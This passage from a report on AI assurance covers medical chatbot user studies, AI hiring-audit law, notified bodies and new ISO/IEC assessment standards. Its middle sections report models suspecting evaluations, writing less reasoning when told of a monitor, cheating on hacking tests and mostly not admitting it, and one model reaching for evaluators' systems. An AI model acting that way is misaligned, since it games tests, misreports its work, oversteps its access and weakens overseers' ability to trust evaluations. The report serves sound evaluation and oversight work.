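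The gap can be much wider when people use the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of ten medical situations and asked them to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when they were given the full descriptions directly. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than the control group.

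The models had the medical knowledge, but users left out symptoms and did not always follow the good suggestions they received. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A higher exam score would not show that improvement, because the exam supplies every relevant fact. A company that sells a medical chatbot to the public should therefore test it with members of the public.

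### When the model suspects a test

Brakes work the same way whether or not an inspector is in the car, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and made the engines run more cleanly during it. A language model can behave differently during a test without anyone programming it to.

In December 2026 UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of its pre-release testing. In 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

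A cautious model might consider that it is being tested and still act exactly as it would have done anyway, but an assessor can hardly tell whether this is so. If a model considers that it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of 500 runs, only 20 runs remain in which it does not. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The other 480 runs are good evidence of the model's behaviour when it suspects a test, but much weaker evidence of its behaviour otherwise.

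The missing figure is how often the model identifies ordinary work as a possible test. If it does so in 96 per cent of customers' tasks too, the suspicion does not distinguish tests from real use, and the results should carry over fairly well. If the rate is 5 per cent, they may not. An assessor should ask for this figure, which the developer could measure from its own logs, with privacy safeguards.

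Models also cheat on tests. UK AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. In one case, the evaluators had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluators' own systems, but did no damage. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

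Cheating can make a test score misleading. If a model finds the answer file, its score overstates its hacking skill, yet the search for the file shows a kind of skill. It also shows a willingness to break rules, which may matter more. An assessor who reads only the scores would miss both. Reading the full record of a sample of runs takes much longer but is hard to avoid.

That record is becoming less informative too. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. When a model can do more without writing, the assessor has less to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the summary, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening,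 some faster than they had expected. Monitors still work well in some cases. For example, they caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

### Where AI audits are already compulsory

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor before they use certain automated hiring tools. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The job-ranking chatbot could fall under this law.

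The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the chatbot shortlists 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Two auditors with the same data should get the same result, which is not true of most AI audits. But the city set no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the chatbot, at least until someone sues under an ordinary discrimination law.

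Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports. The law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignored the law.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced it. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of those might turn out to be compliant on closer examination, but the size of the difference suggests that the result depended more on who was checking, and how thoroughly, than on what the companies had done.

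A law that requires audits can still produce little assurance if it lets companies decide whether they need one and gives the regulator little reason to check. The AI Act similarly lets providers judge whether their Annex III systems pose no significant risk and are therefore exempt, but they must register those systems, which gives inspectors a list to start from.

### Certifiers, notified bodies and outside evaluators

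Certifiers of management systems are probably the easiest assessors to find, and new ones are still entering the market. In July 2026, Aprio, an American accounting and advisory firm, gained accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*).

There are presumably still few ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, which included the standard for the first time, counted more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million were for the standards on quality, environmental management, and health and safety at work. That leaves roughly 330,000 for all the other standards in the survey combined, including the popular one for information security. Meanwhile, a fifth of enterprises in the EU used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001* from EVS,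 Estonia's standards body.

Accreditation alone does not make an organisation a notified body under the AI Act. It must also apply to an authority in its own country, which checks its independence, staff and procedures and then notifies the Commission and the other member states, who have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. A body that already assesses medical devices can assess the chest-scan network against the AI requirements only if its authority has also checked its expertise in AI. Providers should check each body's scope in NANDO, the Commission's public database, before they plan a launch.

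The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, but the first notified body under those rules was designated only in January 2019. In 2023 the EU extended the transition for some older devices to as late as the end of 2028, largely because there were too few notified bodies to assess them in time. AI could face a similar shortage, because AI specialists are scarcer than engineers who understand hip implants, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a certifier can.

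When a notified body takes part, the AI Act lets it examine the training and test data in full and, if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, run its own. If other means of checking fail, it can also ask for access to the model, including its weights.

Outside evaluators of the most advanced models have no such right in most countries and depend on what the developer allows. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a plan from the evaluation company Apollo Research to place independent evaluators inside the developer. They would test specific claims about how the developer monitors its own models, for instance that monitors cover every internal use and would detect a model running where it should not. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

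Claims like these do fairly well on the four questions. A single unmonitored use disproves the claim about coverage, so assessors have little room to disagree. An evaluator inside the company can look for one, but an outsider with only a chat window cannot. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it would carry out such evaluations. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also be reluctant to report findings that embarrass them. A fixed-term contract that the developer cannot end early and a right to publish the main findings would help. Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors need much the same protection.

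### New standards for schemes and tests

ISO and IEC are trying to fill some of these gaps with ISO/IEC 42007, which ISO describes as a high-level framework and guidance for developing and operating assessment schemes for AI systems. An assessment scheme is the set of rules under which assessors examine a product and decide whether it passes. A joint group of SC 42 and CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, is drafting the document, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

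A society of radiologists could use the ISO/IEC 42007 framework to design a quality mark for networks that read chest scans. The society would have to decide which networks qualify, what drop in accuracy to allow, where the test scans come from, which laboratories may run the tests, and how long the mark lasts once the supplier retrains the network. It would also have to set the thresholds itself, because the standard is only guidance. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, expects the standard to help scheme owners build the special requirements of AI into their rules.

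In December 2024, CEN and CENELEC published a technical report that reviews existing assessment methods and looks for gaps, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024* (2024). It distinguishes assessments of products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people. For example, a certificate for a supplier's staff training applies to people, so it does not show that the supplier's product conforms.

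The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the tests themselves. Part 2 applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to decide which tests the system needs (ISO, 2025). The certifier SGS outlines Parts 3 and 7 in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 series* (2026). AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* gives the development stage of Part 3, and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from Serbia's standards body ISS, gives that of Part 7.

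| Document | What it is meant to add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42007 | A framework for designing assessment schemes for AI systems | Enquiry draft; German comments closed on 3 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | A risk-based way to choose tests | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Methods for checking that a system behaves as intended, including formal proofs and simulation | Draft technical specification |
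| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Guidance on planning and running red-team tests | Early project, registered in April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality of generative systems that answer text prompts | Early project |

Part 7 would probably help most with language models. Two red teams testing the same model can easily spend different amounts of time, try different attacks and count success differently, so their reports are almost impossible to compare. Shared rules on what to plan and record would make these differences visible. But Part 7 is intended as guidance for any technology, so it probably won't give buyers a list of attacks that every model must withstand.

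### Is it too early to standardise?

Some of these methods are so new that writing them into standards could do harm. Suppose a committee had decided early in 2026 that assessors must read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and pass the model if they find none. By December, models could do far more without writing their reasoning down, so a pass would have meant less. The committee might not have to review the standard for five years. In the meantime, certifiers would have trained their auditors in the method, and companies that had paid to comply would oppose a harder one.

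The argument against waiting is that it leaves each supplier to choose its own test, and suppliers tend to choose tests they pass. A buyer cannot reliably compare reports from three companies that each use different questions, graders and definitions of harm. Common methods also improve through use, because many people run them and report the faults. Bean and colleagues hold, without contradiction, that the science of evaluating language models is in its early stages and that the need for shared standards is pressing.

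How much of a test to standardise should depend on how well people understand it. Engineers know enough about noise, blur and rotation to fix the methods for image classifiers now. For safety evaluations of language models, it makes more sense to standardise the report first. A company should have to disclose how many runs it made, how many the model refused, how often the grader agreed with people, how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and who chose the questions. These requirements would remain useful when a better attack or a model that conceals more appears. The tests themselves could go into technical specifications that committees replace often.

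A developer that reported an escape rate would then have to publish both figures, 45 per cent and 16 per cent, along with the number of refusals.
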